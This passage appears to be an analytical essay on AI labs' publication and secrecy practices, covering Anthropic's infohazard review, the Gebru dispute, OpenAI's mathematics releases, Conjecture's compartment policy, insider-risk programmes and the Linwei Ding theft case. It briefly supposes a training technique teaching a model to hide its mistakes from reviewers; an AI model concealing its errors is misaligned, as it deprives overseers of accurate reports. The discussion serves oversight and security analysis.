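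According to Shevlane, OpenAI's staff anticipated this and discussed it before publication, delaying the papers by some months before releasing them. He argues that what labs can practically control tends to shape what they call risky. Models are easier to guard than ideas, and a paper brings its authors credit. On this view, the attention paid to models in 2019 and 2020 is a poor guide to where the danger lay.

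### Anthropic's review

In 2023, Anthropic said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It said it weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI in general, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. It declined to discuss in detail what it regards as safe, saying that would be irresponsible.

The account came in reply to a reader who had asked why the company published nearly all its safety research but generally kept its capabilities work private. The reader's example was Hyena, an AI model design from a Stanford lab that aimed to handle much longer texts with much less computing. Its inventors credited published research on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained model. People usually count interpretability as safety work, but here it helped someone design a more capable system. A lab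 that sorts its papers by subject would miss such cases, which is a good argument for reviewing each paper individually.

The procedure's weakness is that outsiders know only that it exists. Anthropic didn't say who carries out the review, whether the reviewers can block a release or what counts as a difficult case, and it does not appear to have published those details since. Keeping the criteria vague may be sensible, because a list of forbidden topics would point to promising ideas, but naming the people or offices that decide would be much less risky.

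### A blocked paper and an embargo at Google

Google's best-known publication dispute was over a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, wrote it in late 2020 with colleagues inside and outside Google. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* covered the energy and money the models consume, the prejudices they absorb from internet text, and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding.

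Google managers told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru said she would arrange to leave unless Google told her who had objected and why. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper overlooked recent work on reducing energy use and bias. The dispute had made the paper famous by the time it came out in March 2021.

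By contrast, researchers at Google DeepMind described a general policy in 2025. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on papers considered strategic and a requirement for several approvals before publication, in addition to the stricter vetting and held-back papers mentioned earlier. In the summary's paraphrase, DeepMind responded that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

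In both cases the researchers learned that someone above them had objected, but the company decided how much to explain. The cases differed mainly in the reasons given, with Dean defending Google's decision on grounds of quality and procedure, while DeepMind more or less conceded that competition played a part.

### Is danger a cover story?

Labs are often accused of citing danger to protect their profits or reputation. That charge fits neither Google case, because Google didn't cite danger in either. It better fits OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, where many researchers took the warning as a way of claiming credit for a breakthrough. Shevlane explains that the tone of an announcement can't settle a lab's motive, because a powerful new ability both earns the lab credit and creates risk, so any lab that warns people about its model is also boasting about it.

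A lab's conduct is better evidence of why it is withholding a result. A lab that fears a result will do harm has reason to inform the people who could build a defence, to say what would have to change before it publishes, and to let someone outside examine the evidence. A lab that is guarding a trade secret has little reason to do any of this. The length of the delay is also a clue. A fixed embargo suits a commercial lead, which shrinks steadily as rivals catch up, but a hazard lasts until a defence is ready, which may take two weeks or ten years. A six-month embargo on every strategic paper therefore looks more like a way to protect a commercial lead than a precaution against harm.

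By these standards, OpenAI's record on GPT-2 is mixed. It promised to discuss its strategy again within six months, and it had released every version within nine. But before releasing the larger models, it didn't share them with the wider research community, including people trying to detect machine-written text. Grover's lead author thought that was the most dangerous part of the policy, since defenders would have no answer when someone malicious built a better generator.

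There is also a reasonable case for commercial secrecy. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, and OpenAI built its business on it. No company is obliged to give its competitors another result that valuable. If publishing a cheaper training method would push every lab to hurry, keeping it secret also benefits the public, even if the company does so for profit.

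Withholding research to protect a company's reputation is much harder to defend. A paper on the weaknesses of a company's model may help attackers, but customers, regulators and other researchers need nearly all of that information more. A company may fairly insist on good scholarship, as Dean said Google was doing. The test is whether flattering papers meet the same standard, but only the company can see which papers it turned down.

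### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws quickly, but gave access only to selected organisations. The company also withheld details of flaws that software makers had not yet patched, as coordinated disclosure requires.

Everyone, including attackers and rival labs, still learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. Anthropic accepted this attention hazard in order to warn software maintainers. That seems reasonable, because the maintainers needed time to prepare and another lab would probably have reached the same ability before long. The announcement did not include enough detail for a rival to reproduce the model.

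Outsiders can check secrecy about a flaw more easily than the restriction on the model. The secrecy ends when the flaw is patched, and anyone can then see whether the flaw was real and how serious it was. The restriction on the model has no similar end point, and the company alone judged who should have a head start in defending their systems.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts, October 2026

Five months later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had tried it because of online rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the remark and expresses doubt that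 Altman was telling the whole truth. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, cites a report that more than 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If Altman's account is right, a rumour that contained no method and may not even have been true led a competitor to spend a great deal of computing on the right question.

On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training only on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems. OpenAI said the pace had surprised its own mathematicians, who were discussing how to inform their field. It didn't say which problems the model had solved or when it would publish the proofs, and mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim.

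OpenAI had meanwhile approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They chose instead to set up an independent group of nine, called AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer, a member, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they had signed nothing limiting their public statements or their choice of advisers, apart from a duty of confidentiality. According to Rai, they are not to advise OpenAI on how fast its mathematical research should go.

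AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. In its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group first asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. It wanted labs that go ahead anyway to publish promptly, without marketing, and to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

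OpenAI followed some of the group's requests on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company supplied many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI did not name the model or release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. It also rejected the group's first request, saying it needed to keep testing internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists.

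A competitor could learn a lot from what OpenAI disclosed, even without seeing its methods. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. If so, the results came from the strength of the model rather than an elaborate arrangement of agents, and a rival would know where to put its effort. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating those claims as "unverified" until people could use the model and repeat the results.

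Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a computer-checked proof, according to the same article. Publication therefore exposed mistakes quickly, as it is meant to. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, criticized the release as a demonstration of power, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

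Nearly all of this argument was about credit, checking and the future of mathematics, but mathematical results can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier batch of results from an unreleased model, included one on lattice cryptography, the basis of several encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. A proof that weakened such a scheme would be like a software flaw, except that replacing the scheme everywhere could take years. OpenAI's October statement describes advice on how to present and share the results, but doesn't mention any check for results that could weaken encryption.

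### Pachocki's essay, November 2026

On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models had done in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs usually guard such figures as trade secrets, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

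The measure is *log-perplexity*. A model reads a text it has not trained on and, at each step, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, a token being a word or part of one. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower number means better predictions. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual here, a log-perplexity of *L* means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens is e⁻ᴸ. The test text was a sample of OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

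| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An internal model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but he expects it to be transformative |

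Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a limit, based partly on this number, that none of them would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. The number is distantly related to the Wikipedia score that critics laughed at in 2019. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He didn't say who had approved the disclosure.

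He described no training method, but rivals could still learn more than OpenAI's position. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, and then a large improvement. Pachocki attributed the jump mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. A lab unsure whether better pretraining was still worth the money now had a fairly strong hint that it was. The GPT-3 papers revealed the same kind of knowledge in 2020, but this time OpenAI published it to slow the field down.

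That is doubtful, because the perplexity score leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including most of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Labs that use different test texts and tokens also can't compare scores directly. Pachocki proposed no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If the race model is right, publishing each lab's position could ease a race or intensify it, depending on how close the competitors turn out to be.

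Microsoft soon reported a figure of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base, which it could do only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test. Others called on Anthropic to follow. OpenAI had said that releasing its numbers had a drawback, so the numbers could still be sensitive, though one of those calling on Anthropic argued that OpenAI's willingness to release them showed they couldn't be very sensitive. Thezvi suggested that Anthropic might have a different difficulty, because it had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Any new figure could lead investors to sue over its absence from the prospectus. If he is right, a lab's securities lawyers may now be able to delay a safety disclosure that its scientists want to make.

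## Who inside the lab is told?

A chief scientist and a lawyer can argue over whether to disclose a result only if both know about it. Labs rarely publish their rules on which employees are told what. Conjecture, a London company, is an exception. Connor Leahy co-founded it in March 2022, less than three years after he decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the company's rule word for word, except for the section on computer security.

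Conjecture's rule covers only results that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. It would not cover a model's skill with pathogens or a flaw in a web browser. Conjecture also stated that the rule did not apply to threats to its reputation, so a manager would have trouble using it to suppress an awkward finding.

Conjecture listed five disclosures that it would presume to be hazardous. Three would share code that trains a model faster, a technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two are attention hazards, which would reveal to outsiders that the company uses a published technique to train models faster, or even that it is interested in one. Anyone can already read about the technique, so the company is withholding only the hint that a competent team thinks it is worth trying.

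### Secret, private and public

Every project at Conjecture had one of three disclosure levels. Project members could discuss a *secret* project only with named individuals, and a *private* project only with certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another research organisation. They could discuss a *public* project with anyone. The company advised staff to avoid the private level where they could, because its boundaries were vague.

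Conjecture preferred to apply these levels to whole projects, since people find it easier to keep track of one secret than of a hundred. The company accepted that this meant keeping some harmless ideas secret along with the dangerous ones.

Each secret or private project had an *access document*. For a secret project, it named everyone who knew about the project, including outsiders, and listed any facts that members could share more widely. The members had to agree in writing on each of those facts. Everything else connected with the project was secret, and members who weren't sure whether something was connected had to ask. Conjecture called the document a minor security hazard, presumably because a thief could use it to find people to approach, but without it nobody would know who was allowed to talk to whom.

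At Conjecture, the *appointed infohazard coordinator* had access to all secret and private projects. Leahy, the chief executive, held the role, and three colleagues were in line to succeed him. The coordinator gave staff someone to consult about doubtful cases. Conjecture also wanted whoever was running the company to know what it was working on and what it was deliberately leaving alone.

By default, members were to share secret and private information by talking rather than in messages or documents. Conjecture warned that online documents keep their editing history, so readers may be able to recover deleted passages. Talking leaves fewer records, which also gives colleagues less to check.

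### Who sets the level, and who can change it

When a project began, the coordinator and the project's leader met to discuss what information it covered, where that information was already written down, who knew it and who should. They then chose a secrecy level. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the matter was too complicated for him to agree at once. Even if no one asked, any new project that could conceivably lead to a capability advance was supposed to start as secret.

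Conjecture's choice is the reverse of Navaie's code for safety research, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold a result. It makes sense for the first weeks of a project, when nobody knows what the project will find and a secret can still be made public later. It makes less sense after a year, because people tend to leave defaults unchanged.

| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
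| New project starts as secret | Anyone may ask, and the coordinator must justify a refusal |
| Secret to private | Every member of the project, and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator, and usually the project leader, after the proposer has made the case |
| New person joins a secret project | Members may object, but the coordinator has the last word |

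Loosening a restriction was much harder than imposing one. Every member of a project held a veto, so one mistaken colleague could keep a harmless result restricted. A secret result faced these vetoes twice, first to become private and then to become public. The outsiders would also have to learn something about the result before voting on it. Conjecture was still recruiting them when it published the policy, and suggested four well-known AI alignment researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

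Any member could propose telling one more person. The proposer first spoke to the project leader, then informed all the current members and gave them a chance to object. If anyone objected, the coordinator decided, so members could not block a newcomer themselves. If nobody objected, the coordinator could still refuse, though Conjecture expected him to do so only when he had private information about why the newcomer was a bad choice.

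### What happened to someone who leaked

Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job immediately. The coordinator decided whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who already knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy himself was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would judge the case, perhaps with help from outside reviewers.

Conjecture treated mistakes leniently and asked people to report them quickly. An employee who blurts out a secret at a party probably won't report it if she expects to lose her job, and the company then can't limit the damage. In one of Conjecture's practice scenarios, an employee realises after a conversation that he has said too much. He should tell his project leader and the coordinator before he goes back to the people who heard him, since asking them to keep quiet would confirm that the idea matters.

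In another scenario, an outside researcher mentions an idea close to a secret project. The employee may listen but may not share similar information in return, even if the two are unlikely to meet again. The company also warned staff against boasting to romantic partners. It reasoned that an employee may trust her partner completely, but if everyone makes that exception, all her colleagues have to trust him too.

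Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy put a strain on its employees. Many were young immigrants who socialized largely with their co-workers, and they mostly talked to one another about work. The company thought lonely or stressed employees were more likely to reveal secrets, which made the strain a security problem too. It considered, but did not promise, giving each person at least one project they could discuss freely or letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret.

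### Thirty people and one secret

If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *q*, and they act independently, the probability that all of them do is *q*ⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people. The last column of the table shows the opposite extreme from independence, in which either everyone keeps quiet or everyone talks.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 30 do, if independent | All 30 do, if they all behave alike |
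|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 99% |
| 95% | 21% | 95% |
| 90% | 4% | 90% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out". That is too strong for the first row, where secrets usually don't leak. The other rows support the conclusion only if each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's. Among colleagues it often isn't, because they share managers, habits and grievances.

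Suppose that each employee keeps every secret with probability 99% in four companies out of five, and that a bitter dispute has lowered the figure to 79% in the fifth. The average employee is still 95% reliable. If the figure were 95% in every company, all 30 people in a company would stay silent 21% of the time. Here they stay silent 59% of the time, because most of the leaks happen in the company with the dispute.

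Compartments can also achieve less when leaks have a shared cause. If people act independently and each is 95% likely to stay silent, cutting the list from 30 names to five raises the chance that everyone stays silent from 21% to 77%. In the example with the dispute, the same cut raises it only from 59% to 82%. Settling the dispute would raise it to 74% with all 30 people still on the list.

The calculation also doesn't account for time. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret for one year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance that 30 people all keep it for five years is only 22%. Conjecture acknowledged that old secrets are harder to keep, but added that this matters less if powerful AI is coming soon.

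### What became of Conjecture's policy

Conjecture had published its rule partly so that others would adopt something similar. Two labs with matching rules could talk more freely, since each would know how the other handles confidential information. In *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), the company reported that the policy now bound all its employees and that many organisations had praised it. None had publicly committed to a similar policy, and as far as Conjecture knew, only one had adopted one privately.

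A later edition, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), replaced the named successors with job titles. This edition was on the company's website in December 2024 but kept the original date. It still required a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree before a private result became public, but no longer suggested who they might be. It also dropped a promise to write better guidelines for choosing a level once the policy had been tried for some months.

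In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. The company does not appear to have published how many projects it kept secret, how often people leaked information or how many requests the coordinator refused. The policy is therefore a good example of the rules a lab can write, but outsiders cannot tell how well it worked.

### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published no comparable rule. A Financial Times report from July 2025 described a system at the company called *information tenting*, in which employees could work only on projects they had specific clearance for. Other outlets' accounts of the practice summarise that report, so they add no independent evidence.

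OpenAI restricted who could discuss o1, a model designed to reason through problems, which it developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, while The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that only colleagues with access could discuss o1 with the people working on it. Under either version, a researcher had to find out whether colleagues had access before discussing the project with them in a shared part of the office.

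According to McKay, the restrictions made it very hard for some employees to do their jobs. A source who knew how the system worked told the Financial Times that staff had access to "everything or nothing". OpenAI later refined the system, but the summaries don't explain how.

An all-or-nothing rule is especially awkward for testing. Someone who checks whether a new model can help with a cyberattack needs to use the model and know roughly what it can do, but doesn't need to know how the company trained it. With only one kind of clearance, the company must either tell the tester the training method too or do without her. Conjecture's access document could handle this case, because the members could list the few facts a tester needs.

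The accounts present the changes mainly as a defence against copying. OpenAI suspected that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used *distillation*, training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Tents help protect an unpublished training method, but they do little against distillation, since a rival can collect outputs by using the product like any other customer. McKay dates the first changes to the summer of 2024, months before DeepSeek's release in January 2025 alarmed the industry. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security.

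The training method behind o1, like the cheaper training method, was both a trade secret and a possible information hazard, so outsiders can't easily tell which concern led OpenAI to limit which employees knew about it.

### "Regular clearance" at Anthropic

Under its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic produces a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses how dangerous Anthropic's models are and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. The current version of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to giving the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees. All "regular-clearance" staff get a version with minimal redactions.

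The phrase implies that some employees have another kind of clearance. Anthropic doesn't define it in the policy, explain how an employee gets more access, or specify who chooses the 200. It does list reasons for removing material, including legal duties, personal privacy, trade secrets, and the risk that someone could use the information to cause harm. A regular-clearance employee who finds a gap in the report may not be able to tell which reason applies.

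The 200 employees who read the original report can object if the public version, which leaves out more, omits something that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. If the report also covers a model that can largely automate AI research, Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer when there is such an omission. A few managers could agree to make a public report sound reassuring, but this would be much harder with 200 colleagues reading the original.

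By Conjecture's arithmetic, if each of 200 people independently has a 99% chance of keeping the report to themselves, the chance that all of them do is only 13%. For a 90% chance of complete silence, each person's chance of leaking it could be no more than about one in 1,900. Anthropic may trust its staff that much, or may think it could tolerate a leak. It can also limit the harm from a leak by leaving technical instructions out of the report, since readers can judge a conclusion about weapons without them.

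Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic recommends that developers whose AI can automate AI research adopt "strong internal compartmentalization", controls or monitoring. These should stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the company's rules on using its models. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It also concerns what people can do with a model, rather than what they are told. At Conjecture, only the chief executive had access to every compartment.

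### The argument over compartments

The main argument for compartments is that fewer people can leak. They also help after a leak, because investigators can start with a list of eight names and rule out everyone else. An employee who never learned a secret can't give it away by accident or under threat.

Conjecture itself set out much of the case against limits on internal sharing. When people share what they are doing, the company can steer its research, managers can see whether the work is useful, and two teams don't unknowingly do the same thing. The company also claimed that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only for what they prompt in other people.

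A coordinator who sees everything can in principle catch repeated work, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten secret projects make 45 pairs that might overlap, and 30 make 435. A chief executive won't have time to compare that many. He may also be slow to approve new members, and a team that waits two weeks for each approval will soon stop asking for help.

Compartments can also hide a danger from the people whose job is to find it. The Berkeley physicists who published the first step towards plutonium in 1940 didn't see the risk, because it depended on work at other universities. The same problem can arise within a single lab. Suppose that safety staff approve a model for use throughout the company, while a secret project has found a way to make it far better at breaking into computers. Neither group knows that the approval is based on an outdated assessment of the model.

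The most serious objection to telling only a few people is that it concentrates power. A company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had given feedback on Conjecture's policy, warned with several co-authors in 2025 that a small group might come to control a powerful system unobserved. If only a dozen people know what the system can do, they can use it for their own ends, and their colleagues won't know there is anything to refuse or report. On this view, the possibility of a leak is partly a safeguard.

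Nobody has documented such a takeover at an AI lab, but leaks and thefts have happened. That is a reason to take leaks seriously now, but it is weak evidence about how the two dangers will compare once the systems are much more powerful. People who mainly fear a foreign intelligence service will want smaller compartments than people who mainly fear the lab's own leaders, and more research on leak rates won't settle that disagreement.

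A lab can avoid part of the conflict by deciding separately who is told each kind of fact. The ratings below are judgements and would vary from case to case.

| Fact about a secret project | Value to a rival | Value to a colleague looking for danger or abuse |
|---|---|---|
| How the training method works | High | Low |
| That the method works at all | Moderate to high | Low |
| What the resulting model can do | Moderate | High |
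| Who is using the model, and for what | Low | High |

A lab can therefore keep a training method to a handful of people and still tell many employees what the model can do and who is using it. The separation is imperfect because a striking list of abilities suggests that some new method works, which is useful for a rival to know. OpenAI's all-or-nothing tents, as the source described them, didn't allow this separation.

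### A standing right to know

One remedy is to give certain safety and security staff a permanent right to enter any compartment. Otherwise they would have to persuade a project leader that they need to know about the work, which is difficult when they have not yet been told what it involves.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much safety reviewers add to the risk of a leak. Suppose a lab has 20 secret projects, each known to five people who work on nothing else. Each person has a 1% chance of leaking, independently, and a leaker reveals everything they know. Each secret then has a 4.9% chance of getting out. If the lab adds the same three safety reviewers to every project, that chance rises to 7.7%. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting a danger that the team has missed, the three together have a 49% chance. For most projects, the added review seems worth the added risk.

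The serious drawback is that three reviewers now know all 20 secrets, whereas before the change a single leaker could reveal only one. There is a 3% chance that at least one reviewer leaks, which would expose all 20 at once. A foreign intelligence service would also know which three people to bribe or threaten. Conjecture took a smaller version of this risk with its coordinator.

The lab could divide the projects among the reviewers, giving each at most seven. Each secret's chance of leaking would fall to 5.9%, but each project would have only one reviewer, with a 20% chance of spotting the danger. Nobody would see all the projects together, so a danger that depends on two of them could be missed. As a compromise, each reviewer could read short descriptions of all the projects and full details of a few.

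Safety and security staff also need different information. A security officer has to know where a secret is stored and who can open it, but can usually protect a folder without reading it. A safety reviewer has to know what a model can do and how people are using it. Giving reviewers a right to know only those facts would expose much less than unlimited access, though they would sometimes need to know the method too, for example to judge whether a training technique has taught a model to hide its mistakes.

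Reviewers may also keep quiet about a danger they see if the head of the secret project can influence their pay or dismiss them. Anthropic's commitment to 200 readers partly avoids this, since no manager can easily pressure so many people. But it doesn't reserve any of those places for safety staff.

A right to see any secret is also of little use to people who don't know which secrets exist. Conjecture's ideal was that nobody without a need to know would even learn how many secret projects there were. For reviewers to use their right, a lab would have to keep an index with a line or two on each project and show it to somebody outside the chief executive's control, such as a designated board member. The index wouldn't need to include any methods, but a spy would still want it because it would show which projects the lab thought worth hiding.

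## How do labs guard against insiders who leak or steal?

Compartments limit how many people know a secret, but a lab still has to trust those people. Companies therefore run *insider-risk programmes*, which cover whom they hire, what each person can access and how they respond when someone behaves oddly. AI labs publish little about theirs. Most of the public evidence comes from court cases, a few company policies and the advice of security researchers.

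### From hiring to departure

An insider-risk programme usually begins with *vetting*, in which the employer checks a candidate's identity, work history and outside interests. This is partly because a hostile organisation may try to get its own candidate hired, one of the 44 methods of attack that RAND lists. But vetting can't predict what people will do years later. The software engineer Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began stealing its AI secrets three years later, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A lab can repeat its checks when people move to more sensitive work. Judging people by nationality is a poor substitute for these checks. The Wire China reports that the US government ended its "China Initiative" in 2022, after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin.

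Under *least access*, employees can open only the files and systems their work requires, and they lose that access when they change jobs. In 2024, RAND advised labs to reduce the number of people with access to a model's weights. Restricting access limits what an insider can steal, though it wouldn't have kept Ding away from the systems he worked on.

A few actions are dangerous enough to require *two-person approval*. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. A thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. If one employee in a hundred would help steal the weights, and the lab picks the approver at random, both people would be thieves in only one pair in 10,000. A thief who can choose the approver has much better odds, so the lab should make that choice. It should also keep requests rare, since someone who approves fifty a day will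 stop reading them.

*Logging* means keeping a record of who opened, copied or sent what. Investigators can use the log to reconstruct what happened, provided the people it covers can't edit it, but it doesn't stop anyone from leaking or stealing.

Security staff then look for unusual behaviour, such as an employee downloading hundreds of files from a project she left months ago. Most of the people they flag will be innocent. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, three of whom steal something during the year, and its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 33 people, of whom about 30 have stolen nothing. Investigators should therefore ask questions before accusing anyone.

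When someone leaves, the lab closes their accounts, collects their equipment, reminds them of their duty of confidentiality and checks what they copied in their last weeks. The experts RAND consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined five security levels, each named for the kind of attacker a lab at that level could probably stop. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights applies the same scale to ideas. The last column below lists that report's main insider-related requirements for protecting ideas.

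| Level | Attacker | What the lab does about its own people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic precautions, not designed to stop insiders |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Good industry practice and the first compartments |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider such as a senior researcher | An insider-threat programme and formal classification of sensitive information |
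| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Measures such as government-standard vetting, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | Measures of the same kind, with the strictest compartments |

A lab that meets only level 2 therefore has no strong claim to be safe from its own staff. RAND puts a disgruntled researcher in the same group as a criminal gang because the two cost about as much to defend against. The researcher has far less money and expertise than the gang, but already has access. If a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened that researcher, the lab must also defend against the service's resources, and level 3 may not be enough.

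RAND thinks AI companies could probably begin on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 would change researchers' daily work, and some measures might need government help. RAND takes no position on which ideas deserve this protection. A lab may choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

### Why an idea is harder to protect than a file

A frontier model's weights make up a very large file, so a lab can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had such a limit. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The same limit wouldn't stop an employee from taking a five-kilobyte page explaining how the lab trained the model, because the page would take five thousandths of a second to copy and the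 employee could also simply remember it.

Since ideas are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, a thief can target the least protected copy. RAND added six attack methods, such as coaxing a secret out of an employee in conversation, to its earlier list because they apply especially to ideas. At a 2025 workshop, its experts consistently ranked such human methods as the greatest threat.

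Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen training method is useful only to someone who can train a model, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. RAND cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a leaked method that halves the computing needed for training equals about eight months of average progress. Competitors would make up the difference in roughly that time without stealing anything, which limits how long the secret is worth guarding.

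The law also protects files better than ideas. American trade-secret law can cover a specific secret that someone has memorised, but courts let employees take their general skill with them, and California, where many AI labs are based, generally won't enforce an agreement not to join a competitor. A former employer then has to prove that a rival's new method came from a particular person's memory and not their skill. Ding oversimplified the law in August 2022, when a Chinese business partner asked him whether a Google library came with confidentiality requirements. According to The Wire China, he replied that the documents did, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job".

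### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding worked on the software for Google's AI data centres. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied confidential documents to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, without telling Google, and told investors he could copy and modify Google's technology.

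Google missed a chance to catch Ding, according to The Wire China's report on the trial. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him in China. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed an affidavit that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. On 29 December, Google received a tip about his activities in Beijing. Staff then went through his laptop's logs, found hundreds of uploads and informed the FBI within days.

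By then Ding's first upload was 19 months old. He had taken more than 14,000 pages, of which the government said 2,425 contained trade secrets. The uploads behind the case took place well before the investigator accepted a signed promise, so a wider search of the logs at that point might have found them. Door logs can also mislead a lab, because they record where a badge was scanned but not who scanned it. In *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, its 2024 announcement, the Justice Department alleged that Ding had let another employee scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China.

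Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had taken personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them. The jury still convicted him in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence didn't prove Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government when he copied the files. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, months after the period covered by the charges. Labs can use logs to establish what someone took and when, but seldom whom they meant to help.

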